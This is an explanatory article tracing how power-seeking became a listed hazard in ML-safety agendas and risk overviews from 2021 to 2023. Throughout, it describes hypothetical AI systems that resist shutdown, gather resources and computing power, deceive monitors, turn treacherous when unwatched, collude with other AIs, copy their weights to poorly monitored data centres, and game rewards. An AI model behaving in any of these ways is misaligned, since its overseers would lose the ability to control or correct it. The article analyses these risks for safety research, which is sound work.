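# Power-seeking in ML-safety research agendas and overviews of catastrophic AI risk, 2021–2023

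## What were the ML-safety agendas, and what did they inherit?

In the literature on artificial intelligence (AI) safety, power-seeking means that an AI system acquires or keeps resources, influence or options beyond what its task needs or its operators intend. People first argued in philosophy papers and on online forums that capable systems would tend to do this. Between 2021 and 2023, the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks and several co-authors added power-seeking to lists of research topics for people who work on machine learning (ML), the branch of AI in which programs learn their behaviour from data or from trial and error.

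*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) was the first of these agendas. It defines ML safety as research aimed at making the adoption of ML more beneficial, with emphasis on long-term risks and on "long-tail" risks, meaning rare events that do great damage. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) is a guide to judging whether a piece of research makes the worst outcomes less likely. Hendrycks also co-wrote *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 series of online posts for ML researchers. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) is a survey of the dangers written for the general public.

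| Document | Year | Authors | Institutions | Stated readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* | 2021 | Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman, Jacob Steinhardt | UC Berkeley, Google, OpenAI | Mostly technical ML researchers |
| *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* | 2022 | Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika | UC Berkeley, University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Safety researchers, newcomers among them, and people who assess their work |
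| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | 2023 | Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika, Thomas Woodside | Center for AI Safety | A wide audience |

The Center for AI Safety is a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco. Hendrycks founded it with Oliver Zhang in 2022.

In a footnote on the first page of their 2023 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that most of their work is for empirical AI researchers, but that this paper is an exception, with pictures, stories and a simplified style. Its dramatic passages are therefore poor evidence of how they argued when they wrote for ML researchers.

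### The older argument

A capable agent may pursue continued operation, resources and open options whatever its final goal is, so an observer could predict this without knowing the goal. For example, a system might choose its actions by predicting which will best help it win at chess. It cannot win more games if someone switches it off, so staying in operation serves that goal. More computing power lets it examine more moves, and money buys computing power. Because it cannot foresee every obstacle, keeping more options open is also useful. None of this reasoning depends on chess, so it also applies to curing malaria or raising a company's profits.

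An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps to reach another goal, not for its own sake. A driving licence is an instrumental goal for someone who wants it only to get to work.

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, gave the argument its best-known early form, and he too began with chess. Without special precautions, he wrote, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety. He argued that goal-seeking systems would first have reason to model their own operation and improve themselves. Self-improving systems would then have reason to clarify their goals, express them as a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes), and act roughly as economists suppose a rational person acts. They would then have reason to protect themselves and to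 acquire resources and use them efficiently, so on this view a system with a harmless goal could still be harmful.

Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", which he defined as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. A designer may therefore be able to engineer the counteraction, and an ML researcher could take up that part of the argument without the rest.

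Four years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom split the argument into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis holds, with some caveats, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with widely different final goals will tend to pursue much the same intermediate goals, because these are useful for nearly any final goal. Bostrom needed both theses, because if intelligence brought good aims with it, convergence on resources and self-protection would be much less alarming, and if agents with different goals had nothing in common, nobody could predict what a strange goal would lead to. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to far more readers.

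The argument is stronger support for the claim that an agent would have a reason to seek power than for the claim that a given system will seek it. For that to happen, the system must choose actions by their consequences and plan far enough ahead for extra resources to be useful. The benefit must also exceed the effort and risk of getting them, and no contrary aim may outweigh it. An ordinary chess program doesn't meet the first condition, because it only scores positions on the board and its calculations don't include its off switch. Alexander Turner and co-authors later proved a theorem about a version of the argument's claim, and Joseph Carlsmith wrote a long report on it.

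Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, disputes one of Omohundro's drives, self-improvement. He argues that whether an AI seeks to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: the ability to self-improve, the ability to grasp the risk from misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with those of whoever relies on it), and the ability to align the improved version. An AI with only the first two would have reason not to improve itself, since the improved system might not share its goals. Salib thinks the safer orders are much more likely than the dangerous ones. Even if he is right, his argument removes only self-improvement from Omohundro's list. An AI that declined an upgrade to protect its current goals would still be reasoning instrumentally.

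### The model of 2016

The agendas also inherited a format from a different source, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), written by six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and UC Berkeley. They defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design of real-world AI systems. Much public discussion of accidents had focused on superintelligent agents with badly specified objectives. Amodei and colleagues thought accidents could be discussed productively without such scenarios, and that invoking them could lead to imprecise speculation. Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, and called it essential to ground concerns in real ML research.

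The paper names five problems and illustrates each with an office-cleaning robot:

- Avoiding negative side effects. The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Avoiding reward hacking. Its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision or covers the mess up.
- Scalable oversight. It should treat a stray sweet wrapper differently from a stray phone, but it cannot ask the owner about every object.
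- Safe exploration. It may try out ways of mopping, though never with a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Robustness to distributional shift. Strategies that it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Reward hacking is closely related to what the later documents call proxy gaming, which means scoring well on a measurable stand-in for a goal while failing the goal itself. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues gave the example of a student who takes easier courses to protect their grade average.

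Power-seeking is not among the five problems. The closest passage is in the discussion of side effects, where Amodei and colleagues listed "Penalize Influence" as one of several possible remedies. In their example, a cleaning robot should preferably leave its bucket of water outside a room of delicate electronic equipment, even when it has no plan to mop in there. To measure influence, they used empowerment, which is the maximum possible mutual information between an agent's potential future actions and its potential future state. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one learns about one thing by knowing another. An agent in a locked room has low empowerment, and a key raises it because the agent's choices can then affect more of the world. Researchers usually reward agents for empowerment, but Amodei and colleagues suggested penalizing them for it.

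"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" showed why penalizing an agent's empowerment would not quite work. The choice of whether to press a button that cuts power to a million houses counts as only one bit of empowerment. If someone is writing down everything the agent does, its empowerment is at its maximum, though its impact may be slight. A crude penalty could also lead the agent to smash a vase now to remove the option of breaking it later. A simpler penalty, on the distance between the world's present and initial states, has a worse flaw, because the agent would resist change from any source, including other agents' actions.

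That last flaw resembles resistance to human control, but the 2016 paper presents it as a defect of one proposed penalty. The robot with the bucket of water also differs from Omohundro's robot. It holds influence because that was convenient, and the danger is that the water might spill, whereas Omohundro's robot gathers resources as a means to its goal and resists the people who would stop it. The 2016 paper does mention shutdown, in a parenthesis, as "an interesting problem in its own right". Its discussion of reward hacking also notes that an agent may have an incentive to coerce or harm a human who is part of the process that gives the reward. The paper cites Bostrom's 2014 book but nothing by Omohundro.

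"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) builds directly on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016). Schulman and Steinhardt co-wrote both papers, and Hendrycks and colleagues described the 2021 paper as "a revised and expanded collection of concrete problems", with five years of hindsight.

### What it means to list a hazard

A hazard is a source of danger with the potential to harm. A wet floor is a hazard even if nobody slips. Hendrycks and Mazeika took the term from safety engineering, along with the equation Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability, in which the multiplication signs only indicate that the factors interact. A chemical plant can reduce the hazard of a leak by using milder chemicals, the exposure by being built far from a town, and the vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing. An engineer can make any of these changes without predicting whether the plant will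 ever leak.

Listing a behaviour as a research hazard is likewise a request for a way to measure it and then a way to reduce it. The reader need not first accept a forecast of catastrophe. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that people often think the gravest risks from AI are improbable, with some estimates in single-digit percentages over the next century, but they still asked for the work.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) shows what such a request can produce. It turns listed problems, including side effects and reward gaming, into small test environments in which a learning agent could fail, and tests two learning algorithms in them. With some tuning, both became good at collecting the reward they could see, but both failed the tests in which that reward was a poor guide to what the designer wanted. The researchers had expected this, since neither algorithm had a built-in mechanism for such cases.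 The paper offers the environments as a possible test suite for future agents, and the results give researchers a baseline to beat. The results are weak evidence about how a far more capable system would behave outside a toy world.

Listing power-seeking as a behaviour to test still relies partly on the older argument, because researchers need a reason to choose it. Omohundro and Bostrom supplied much of that reason. If their reasoning is poor, researchers may carefully measure something that does not matter.

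### Neighbouring hazards

Power-seeking usually appears in these documents alongside related ideas, such as emergent goals. These are goals that nobody specified and that appear in a system through training, scale or interaction. For example, a department set up to process expense claims may come to work mainly to protect its own budget. Hendrycks and Mazeika used a similar example, of departments that capture power and steer a company away from its original goals. An emergent goal can also be instrumental, meaning that it serves some further goal, as self-preservation in an AI system might be.

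A system is deceptive when it creates false beliefs in people or monitors because doing so helps it reach its goal. This doesn't require malice. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to cut emissions only while they were being monitored, and so got good test results without giving up performance.

In a treacherous turn, a system behaves well while it is watched or weak, then changes course once it can get away with it. Drivers do a small version of this when they slow down for a speed camera and accelerate after it. Some of those drivers will be caught another day. Hendrycks and Mazeika worry that there may be no later chance to catch an AI system, because it could pass its monitors, or grow able to overpower them, and then irreversibly bypass human control.

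Existential risk, or x-risk, is risk that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the obvious example, and Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) also included permanent dystopia. Power-seeking is a behaviour that might contribute to such an outcome, and researchers can test for this behaviour in systems far too weak to cause the outcome itself.

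## How did power-seeking become a separate hazard in 2022?

The 2021 agenda had one sentence on power-seeking. In 2022, Hendrycks and two different co-authors gave it its own heading, first in a forum post and then in a paper. The two texts share many sentences. Both pair power-seeking with a research problem, called power-averseness in the post and power aversion in the paper.

### Power-averseness in the forum post

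In *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, the fifth post in the *Pragmatic AI Safety* series, Hendrycks and a co-author revisited many of the areas in the 2021 agenda, added a few, and explained how each bears on existential risk, which the agenda had mostly left out because of its intended audience. They started with alignment, which they defined as reducing the hazards from models pursuing the wrong goals. Power-averseness is the first of their four alignment problems, followed by honest AI, moral decision-making and automated research in moral philosophy.

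The paper describes the problem in one sentence, as giving models an incentive to avoid gaining more power than is necessary. Its wording also allows for a model that avoids power altogether, which is a quite different target. A delivery robot needs a battery, a map and permission to cross the road, so it couldn't make deliveries if it avoided all power. Limiting a model to the power its task needs is more sensible, but someone then has to work out how much that is.

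Hendrycks and his co-author gave three reasons for research on power-seeking. The first, from Omohundro, is that an AI that plans towards goals has an instrumental reason to gain and keep power. The second is that some people will want to build systems that acquire power because such systems would be more useful, and if those systems are misaligned, they could permanently disempower humanity. The third comes from engineering. If one system has enough power to destroy humanity, a single failure is enough, whereas several agents sharing the power may not all fail together. This third reason doesn't depend on what goals the systems have.

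When they wrote the post, they were already working on penalties for power, limits on power, and ways to classify and estimate how much power a model has. They knew of some research on power-seeking in general and on the tendency to resist shutdown, but of no other attempt to make models averse to power. They thought more advanced work could take several forms:

- A model could watch other agents and identify those gaining more power than they need.
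- Its estimates could feed a penalty, which would discourage an agent from seeking power.
- Before an agent began a task, other models could predict what types of power it would require, and how much.
- A model could be averse to power for its own sake, even where power would help it.

The first three of these depend on a measure of power, and neither text has a formula for one. The same difficulty had already come up with empowerment in the 2016 paper. For types of power, Hendrycks and Mazeika cite a 1959 chapter by the social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven, who sorted power by its basis, such as rewards, coercion, legitimacy or expertise. An AI that drafts every briefing for a minister would have no power to punish anyone, but it could have a great deal of power from its expertise. A measure that only counted the actions open to the AI might miss this.

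The post rates each problem with up to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Power-averseness gets three for importance, because models without too much power would be easier to shut down and correct and could do less damage. It gets three for neglectedness, because only a handful of people were working on it. It gets two for tractability. Plenty of easy technical work remained, but the area relies on sequential decision-making (choosing a series of actions that each affect the next), which was less developed than other parts of ML.

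Hendrycks and Mazeika gave power aversion the same ratings and advised researchers to use the product of the three factors as a guide. That product is 18 for power aversion, which ties it with honest AI, moral decision-making and ML for cyberdefence for the highest score among their twelve problems. Adversarial robustness, or making models withstand inputs designed to fool them, scores only 6 because so many people already work on it. The ratings are rough, as Hendrycks and Mazeika said, and people who work on a problem may overrate its importance.

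Hendrycks and his co-author expected power-seeking to become a harder problem as models improve, unlike some other safety problems, because it becomes a more workable strategy and the incentive for it may therefore grow.

They also listed criticisms of each area, without necessarily agreeing with them. One is that power-averse models could be less valuable economically, and especially in war. "What entity wants to limit its power?" they asked, doubting that any military would want the feature without international coordination. Another is that nobody can counteract an instrumentally convergent drive, so all such efforts will fail. Omohundro did not go that far, since his definition of a drive allowed for counteracting it. The criticism about militaries and companies is harder to answer, because it would still apply if the technique worked perfectly. Hendrycks and his co-author accepted much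 of it, writing that power-averseness techniques would have to become more robust to competitive pressure.

### Why power-seeking and not proxy gaming?

Proxy gaming was the more familiar problem, and the 2016 list had included a version of it as reward hacking. The post nevertheless puts it among "possible additional areas" and comments that it was "not clearly an area in its own right". Hendrycks and his co-author thought it looked like adversarial robustness, anomaly detection (flagging unusual inputs or behaviour) and the detection of emergent functionality, applied to sequential decision-making. They also put emergent goals within a system under additional areas, because capabilities would have to advance before anyone could study such goals well.

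Power-seeking probably got its own entry because no established field of ML covered it and researchers had an obvious remedy to work on. Those reasons are weak evidence about whether it is the more likely danger.

The post also mentions a conflict with another safety proposal, which is to train models to prefer states of the world that are easy to reverse, so that mistakes don't become permanent. One way to do this is to reward a model for keeping its options open, but Hendrycks and his co-author warned that current methods of this kind might also increase power-seeking. For example, an agent that never spends its budget can still change its plans, but it also keeps the power that the money gives it.

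### The eight speculative hazards

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* appeared in June 2022. Hendrycks and Mazeika listed eight hazards and failure modes, all of which they called speculative, in this order:

1. Weaponization: people use AI for highly destructive purposes.
2. Enfeeblement: people hand so many important functions to machines that they lose their own know-how and come to depend on them.
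3. Eroded epistemics: misinformation or very persuasive AI makes people worse at reasoning and at deciding things together.
4. Proxy misspecification: a strong AI system games a faulty objective.
5. Value lock-in: the values of one powerful group become permanent, or society gets stuck in a bad arrangement.
6. Emergent functionality: new capabilities or goals appear without warning.
7. Deception: a system misleads people because this helps it reach its goals.
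8. Power-seeking behaviour: a system acquires power because power is useful for many goals, and becomes harder to control.

Weaponization, enfeeblement, eroded epistemics and value lock-in are largely about what people do with AI, while the other four hazards are about how a system itself might behave.

On proxy misspecification, Hendrycks and Mazeika reasoned that goal-directed systems need measurable objectives, so by default they may pursue simplified versions of what people value. Companies already optimize for watch time and click rates, which often conflict with users' wellbeing. The harm from a flawed objective depends partly on the AI's power, and could range from merely poor results to catastrophe if a sufficiently powerful AI optimized the objective to an extreme degree.

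Emergent functionality covers both abilities and goals. People may discover a model's hidden abilities only after deploying it, and if one is dangerous, the effect may be irreversible. In their section on anomaly detection, Hendrycks and Mazeika named self-preservation, deceiving humans and seeking power as instrumental goals that may emerge in AI systems. A model could thus come to seek power even if nobody gave it that goal.

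"X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" argued that a system may win human approval more efficiently by deceiving people than by earning it, and that a system able to deceive has more options than an honest one. Options are a form of power in the sense used here, so a model that seeks power has a reason to keep the ability to deceive.

Hendrycks and Mazeika briefly restated the older argument about power-seeking and added that people have strong incentives to build agents that can accomplish a broad set of goals, and that power is most useful to such agents. They then connected power-seeking to the other hazards, writing that it can give systems an incentive to pretend to be aligned, collude with other AIs and overpower their monitors.

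Together, these passages describe a possible sequence. A system has a faulty goal or develops a new one, power would help it reach that goal, and people would take the power away if they noticed. The system therefore has a reason to hide what it is doing. Each step could happen, but the paper gives no example of an AI system going through the whole sequence.

Honesty might interrupt the sequence, because operators could ask a model about its plans. But according to the forum post, developers who select heavily for models that are both powerful and honest might end up with models that tend to gain the upper hand without knowing it, so even truthful answers might give no warning.

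Hendrycks and Mazeika treated some of the eight hazards as less speculative than others. In an appendix, they wrote that "it has been shown" that agents have incentives to acquire and maintain power, citing the theorem by Turner and co-authors. That sentence omits the theorem's conditions, which they included elsewhere in the paper when they described it as a result about optimal policies in finite Markov decision processes, simplified mathematical models of an agent choosing actions step by step. They also quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. The remark is some evidence that governments will want powerful AI, but it is not evidence about what an AI would seek for itself.

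### A new description of alignment

In the paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika also name power-seeking among the targets of alignment research, along with dishonesty and dangerous goals. The post had defined alignment only in terms of wrong goals.

Under the wider description, a researcher can contribute to alignment without first settling what an AI's goals should be. An assistant with slightly wrong goals and little power can do only limited damage, and its owner can switch it off.

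The description makes another of their claims harder to interpret. They wrote that AIs with substantial power become especially dangerous if not aligned with human values. This is close to circular if being aligned partly means not seeking power. It makes more sense if "aligned" means only that the system has good goals.

### Power-seeking in the risk equation

Hendrycks and Mazeika used their notional equation, Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability, to show how different kinds of research fit together. The equation covers one hazard at a time. "Hazard" stands for how severe and how common that hazard is, "exposure" for how far people or systems are subject to it, and "vulnerability" for how easily it damages them.

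Suppose a company uses an AI agent to buy computing time, and the agent starts opening extra accounts and building up credit that it doesn't need. The research areas would each help with a different part of the problem:

- Alignment lowers the hazard. After training with a power penalty, the agent does this less often, and takes less when it does.
- Monitoring lowers the exposure. A detector flags the unusual purchases, and staff suspend the agent before other parts of the business depend on it.
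- Robustness lowers the vulnerability. The system that approves payments is harder to fool, so the agent's false invoices don't get through.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also included a fourth area, systemic safety, which can reduce all three factors, for example through better cyberdefence for the whole company.

Unlike chemicals in a tank, an agent that seeks power has a reason to disable its monitors and look for weaknesses in the systems around it, so a larger hazard may also mean greater exposure and vulnerability. Hendrycks and Mazeika described a similar idea when they defined a threat as a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability. They also wrote that hazards are neither isolated nor independent. The equation is still a useful reminder to work on several defences, but a company shouldn't assume that its limits on exposure and vulnerability will hold if it fails to control the hazard.

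They also gave a longer version of the equation, which divides the risk by people's ability to cope. They wrote that this ability may be zero if people lose control of a strong AI system, and that the equation then shows existential risks to be "limitlessly great". Division by zero is undefined, and even if the result is treated as limitless, the longer version can't help anyone choose between two existential risks, because both get the same result.

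The paper's better tool for measuring partial progress is "nines of reliability". A system that succeeds with probability p has k = −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so a 90% success rate is one nine and 99.99% is four. Hendrycks and Mazeika assumed, for simplicity, that an existential catastrophe occurs at random at a constant average rate. Each extra nine then makes permanent failure ten times less likely and civilisation's average lifetime ten times longer. On this view, a power penalty that only works most of the time is still worth having, and so is a second safeguard that catches some of the remaining cases.

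Power aversion resembles an existing engineering rule, the principle of least privilege, which says that agents should have only the permissions and power they need for their tasks. Hendrycks and Mazeika included it among their principles of safe design. Under this rule, a hospital receptionist can open the appointment book but not the drugs cabinet. An operator can already apply it to an AI system by restricting the system's accounts and passwords. Power aversion would add a second layer, in which the system doesn't try to gain access beyond what it was given.

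### Capabilities externalities and X-Risk Sheets

One of the three "pillars" of *Pragmatic AI Safety* is that safety research should have minimal capabilities externalities, which are gains in a model's general ability that come as a side effect of the research. Hendrycks and Mazeika thought greater intelligence could make a model either safer or more dangerous, so they didn't want safety researchers to increase it by accident.

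They explained the idea by comparing three models. Model A is the starting point. Model B does better than A on a measure of safety but no better on general ability, while model C does better on both. They considered B the clearer improvement, because C's extra ability might also make it more dangerous. They therefore asked researchers to measure a method's effect on both its safety goal and some indicator of general ability, such as the score in Atari games or the accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of images for models to classify.

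The second measurement matters because safety scores often rise along with ability. Hendrycks and Mazeika found that more accurate ordinary image classifiers also tended to be better at detecting anomalies. A researcher who reported only better anomaly detection might just have built a more accurate classifier.

Power aversion does well by this standard. Hendrycks and his co-author expected it to reduce general capabilities by default, because it restricts a model's options somewhat. But a company or an army might refuse it for the same reason. If safety researchers prefer methods that don't make models more capable, they will produce some that developers have little commercial reason to use. Those methods will be adopted only if regulators require them or developers care enough about safety to use them anyway.

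Some researchers say they must advance capabilities to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika also replied to them, saying that there were already plenty of neglected problems to work on and that the rest of the field would advance capabilities anyway. This reply is reasonable in general but somewhat weaker for power aversion, because the forum post had rated that problem lower for relying on an undeveloped part of ML. Researchers who followed the advice could start on the easy technical work but would then have to wait for others to build better agents.

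To help researchers think about such trade-offs, the paper introduces the X-Risk Sheet, a set of fifteen questions they can answer about their own work. Eight concern the work's long-term effect on advanced AI, six concern the balance between safety and capabilities, and the last is for any other comments. In their answers, researchers describe a way their work might bring existential risks closer and say whether their approach would trade off strongly against economic usefulness.

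Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five papers, including *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and co-authors. Under indirect benefits, they listed safety culture and "community consensus on the importance of power-seeking", so they valued the theorem partly because it might persuade other researchers to take the problem seriously. On the economic question, they compared an AI that doesn't seek power to an employee without ambition, who may be less desirable for certain jobs, but they added that a power-seeking AI could cost far more in the long run by disempowering its operators. That is a good reason for everyone to give up such systems together, but a weaker one for a single company to go first, and Hendrycks and Mazeika concluded that a deeply rooted safety culture would be essential.

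This reliance on a theorem is a little surprising, because the same paper criticises abstract research at length. It argues that researchers can't find out which ideas are bad without quick experiments, and it recommends working on small present-day problems that share important features with future ones, though it allows that abstract philosophical work can clarify goals and uncover possible failures. For power-seeking, it had no such small problem to offer yet, and benchmarks that measure power came later. One of its other sheets covers Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games that test whether an agent behaves morally, but acknowledges that the games contain few opportunities to seek power.

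### The list on the web and in the classroom

The Center for AI Safety later put a version of the eight hazards on its website. Two secondary accounts describe it. DailyAI, a news site, went through the list in 2023, after the Center had published a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. DigitalRosh's *8 Examples of AI Risk* gives a short summary of each item, with these names:

| Place | 2022 paper | Website, as DigitalRosh gives it |
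|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weaponization | Weaponization |
| 2 | Enfeeblement | Misinformation |
| 3 | Eroded epistemics | Proxy gaming |
| 4 | Proxy misspecification | Enfeeblement |
| 5 | Value lock-in | Value lock-in |
| 6 | Emergent functionality | Emergent goals |
| 7 | Deception | Deception |
| 8 | Power-seeking behaviour | Power-seeking behaviour |

DailyAI uses the same order but looser headings, such as "Proxy or specification gaming" and "AI developing emergent goals". Together, the two accounts make the new names fairly certain, though not the page's exact wording.

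"Proxy misspecification" suggests a mistake by the people who wrote the objective, whereas "proxy gaming" describes what the system does with it. "Emergent goals" is narrower than "emergent functionality" because it leaves out unexpected abilities. DailyAI's example under "emergent goals" is GPT-3, an early language model that became able to do basic arithmetic as it grew larger. The older name, "emergent functionality", fits this example better because arithmetic is a new ability, not a new goal.

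Power-seeking kept its name and its place at the end, but the explanations changed. DigitalRosh wrote that companies and governments have economic incentives to create powerful agents, which may be hard to control, but left out the instrumental argument. DailyAI wrote that researchers had "proved the plausibility" of AI systems seeking power over humans. That goes further than Hendrycks and Mazeika, who wrote about agents' incentives to acquire power, not about power over people.

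The press had picked up the idea before then. On 15 April, Business Insider published Gendron (2023), *An AI safety expert outlined a range of speculative doomsday scenarios*, whose headline included the phrase "from weaponization to power-seeking behavior". Those are the first and last items in both versions of the list, so the headline doesn't show whether the new names were in use by then.

The later version of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Risk* page replaces the eight items with four headings: malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. Power-seeking comes under rogue AIs, together with flawed objectives, drifting goals, resistance to shutdown and deception.

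The Center also taught the subject to ML students. According to the *Intro to ML Safety virtual program* announcement, Hendrycks designed and taught the eight-week online course for people with a background in deep learning. *Skill up in ML for AI safety*, another announcement of the course, gives examples of the existential hazards covered in the course's final section: weaponization, proxy gaming, treacherous turns, deceptive alignment (a model pretending to share its developers' goals), value lock-in and persuasive AI. Neither "emergent goals" nor power-seeking is among them.

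Power aversion had its own lecture in the syllabus, between honest models and machine ethics. Its topics were power penalties and ways to define the bases of power in social, economic and governmental terms. One copy of the syllabus has slides for this lecture but no recording, and marks it "TBC early 2023".

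## How did the 2023 overview of catastrophic risks frame rogue AI?

In June 2023, a year after the list of eight hazards, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside published *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. Power-seeking was now part of a chapter on rogue AIs, meaning AI systems that pursue goals against human interests and that people can no longer steer. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had used the term earlier that year in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, where he wrote that the most likely rogue AIs were goal-driven. He thought the language models of the time had little or no agency, but that people could turn them into goal-driven systems.

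Hendrycks and colleagues described the paper in a footnote as "for a wide audience, unlike most of our writing". They gave each source of risk a fictional story, some suggestions, and a description of how things would look if all went well. An appendix answers questions a newcomer might ask, such as why nobody can just tell AIs to follow Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics.

### Four sources of risk

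The overview sorts risks by what causes them:

| Source | Type of cause | What goes wrong | Some suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Someone uses AI to do harm on a large scale, for example by making a pathogen | Better biosecurity, limited access to the most dangerous models, legal liability for developers |
| AI race | Environmental or structural | Competition pushes countries and companies to deploy unsafe AI or hand control to it | Safety regulation, international coordination, public control of general-purpose AI |
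| Organizational risks | Accidental | People make mistakes with a complex system, even without ill will or outside pressure | Audits, several layers of defence, strong information security |
| Rogue AIs | Internal | The system itself pursues goals that people don't want | Research on control, limits on risky uses, an international off-switch |

The least obvious of these causes is structural. Suppose military leaders think that giving their weapons more autonomy carries a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI, but that holding back carries a 99% chance of losing a war. They may accept the 10% risk, and their opponents may reason the same way. A catastrophe could then happen without anyone wanting it or any AI having a hidden goal.

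An accident can start with a small coding error. Researchers at OpenAI were training a model to write uplifting responses when they accidentally flipped the sign of its reward during a code cleanup. Overnight, the model began producing hateful and sexually explicit text.

Hendrycks and colleagues discussed rogue AI last. They called it a more technical problem than the other risks and described its mechanisms as "more speculative", in contrast to persistent threats, such as malicious people, and "robust processes including evolution". They thought the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe would be a failure to coordinate and stop AI races, rather than rogue AI.

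That ranking is less clear than it looks, because one source of risk can contribute to another. In one of the overview's examples, competition leads companies to spend less effort on making models controllable, and a company then releases a powerful system and loses control of it. That catastrophe would count as both an AI race risk and a rogue AI risk.

### Proxy gaming and goal drift

The rogue-AI chapter opens with two Microsoft chatbots. Tay began writing hateful tweets less than 24 hours after its release in 2016, after learning the language from internet trolls. Bing told a philosophy professor in 2023 that it could blackmail and hack him. Both cases are good evidence that companies release systems they can't fully control, but neither chatbot gained power or held on to a goal.

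The first of the chapter's four mechanisms is proxy gaming. A more capable system can find more loopholes in a flawed measure, and a system with more power to act in society has more ways to exploit them.

Hendrycks and colleagues took their main example from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players also score points by hitting targets along the course. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an AI to play it. The AI found a spot where it could hit the same three targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. It crashed into other boats and set its own on fire, but still scored more points than it could have by following the course.

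Another example is less like gaming. In 2019, researchers studied software that used patients' recent healthcare costs to estimate who needed extra care. Because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, the software identified fewer than half of the Black patients it should have. The software caused harm because its designers chose a poor measure, not because it exploited a loophole.

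The overview presents this mechanism with the most confidence because people have already observed it in AI systems. It presents the step to catastrophe more tentatively, as a worst case that "we can imagine" in which a very powerful agent optimizes a flawed objective without regard for human life.

The second mechanism is goal drift, in which people give early AIs good goals but the goals later change. Hendrycks and colleagues called their discussion of it "the most speculative". They pointed out that individuals gain and lose desires during their lives, and that whole societies can change for the worse, as the United States did when it restricted civil liberties during the Red Scare of 1947–1957.

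The overview also describes a way this could happen, called intrinsification, in which an instrumental goal becomes an end in itself. Its main example is money, which people at first want only for what it can buy. But having money so often comes just before something pleasant that the brain may start to treat money itself as a reward. Some people then keep accumulating it without planning to spend it on anything.

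Something similar could happen in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system repeats behaviour that earns reward. If a condition often holds when an agent succeeds, the agent might begin to seek that condition for its own sake. For example, an agent that usually did better with more computing power might start to pursue computing power even when its task didn't require more.

This would remove a natural limit on power-seeking. An agent that wants money only to buy a spare part has no reason to want more once it has the part, but an agent that wants money for its own sake has no such stopping point. Hendrycks and colleagues applied the idea to power, noting that many influential people desire power for its own sake.

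In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks et al. wrote only that intrinsification, in which an agent comes to value a means as an end in itself, is "feasible" in AI, and all their examples come from people. Goal drift also requires agents that keep adapting, since a model that never changes after training can't acquire new goals. They expected agents to adapt because developers would update them and replace them with new designs. This expectation is reasonable and shows that goals could change, but it doesn't show that they would change towards power.

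### Power-seeking and deception

An agent with an unintended goal isn't necessarily a problem if people have enough power to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore treated power-seeking, the third mechanism, as another important way of losing control. They used the older argument about instrumental goals and added an idea from the study of international relations. Someone who may be attacked and can't rely on others for protection often has good reason to gain power, even if they only want to survive. An AI's circumstances could likewise lead it to seek power even if it didn't value power for its own sake.

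*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* uses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, of an agent whose only task is to fetch coffee. An agent that no longer exists can't fetch coffee, so even this task gives it a reason to preserve itself.

The overview cites a game of hide-and-seek at OpenAI as evidence from a real system. The hiding agents were rewarded only for avoiding the seekers, but they learned to build shelters from the objects around them. This shows that training can produce useful intermediate steps that nobody directly rewarded. It is weak evidence of power-seeking, since the hiders used the shelters for their assigned task and didn't collect more than it needed.

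The chapter also gives conditions under which power-seeking is more likely. An AI with a simple goal may gain little from more control of its surroundings, while one with an ambitious, open-ended goal and little supervision may gain a lot. Competition gives companies a reason to deploy such agents, and some people might build them to do harm. The chapter states with moderate confidence that if nobody deliberately works against power-seeking, people "should expect that it will sometimes emerge".

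Hendrycks and colleagues imagined rogue AIs using dramatic methods, such as stealing cryptocurrency, hiring armed guards, and copying their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to poorly monitored data centres. They added that an AI whose goals conflict with ours, unlike an oil spill, might resist the people trying to contain it. These passages make the danger easier to picture, but they aren't evidence that it is more likely.

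The fourth mechanism, deception, would make the other three harder to notice, because an AI might learn to hide signs of bad goals or growing power from its operators. Current training can also reward deception by accident. For example, people who rate a model's answers may reward it for agreeing with their false beliefs.

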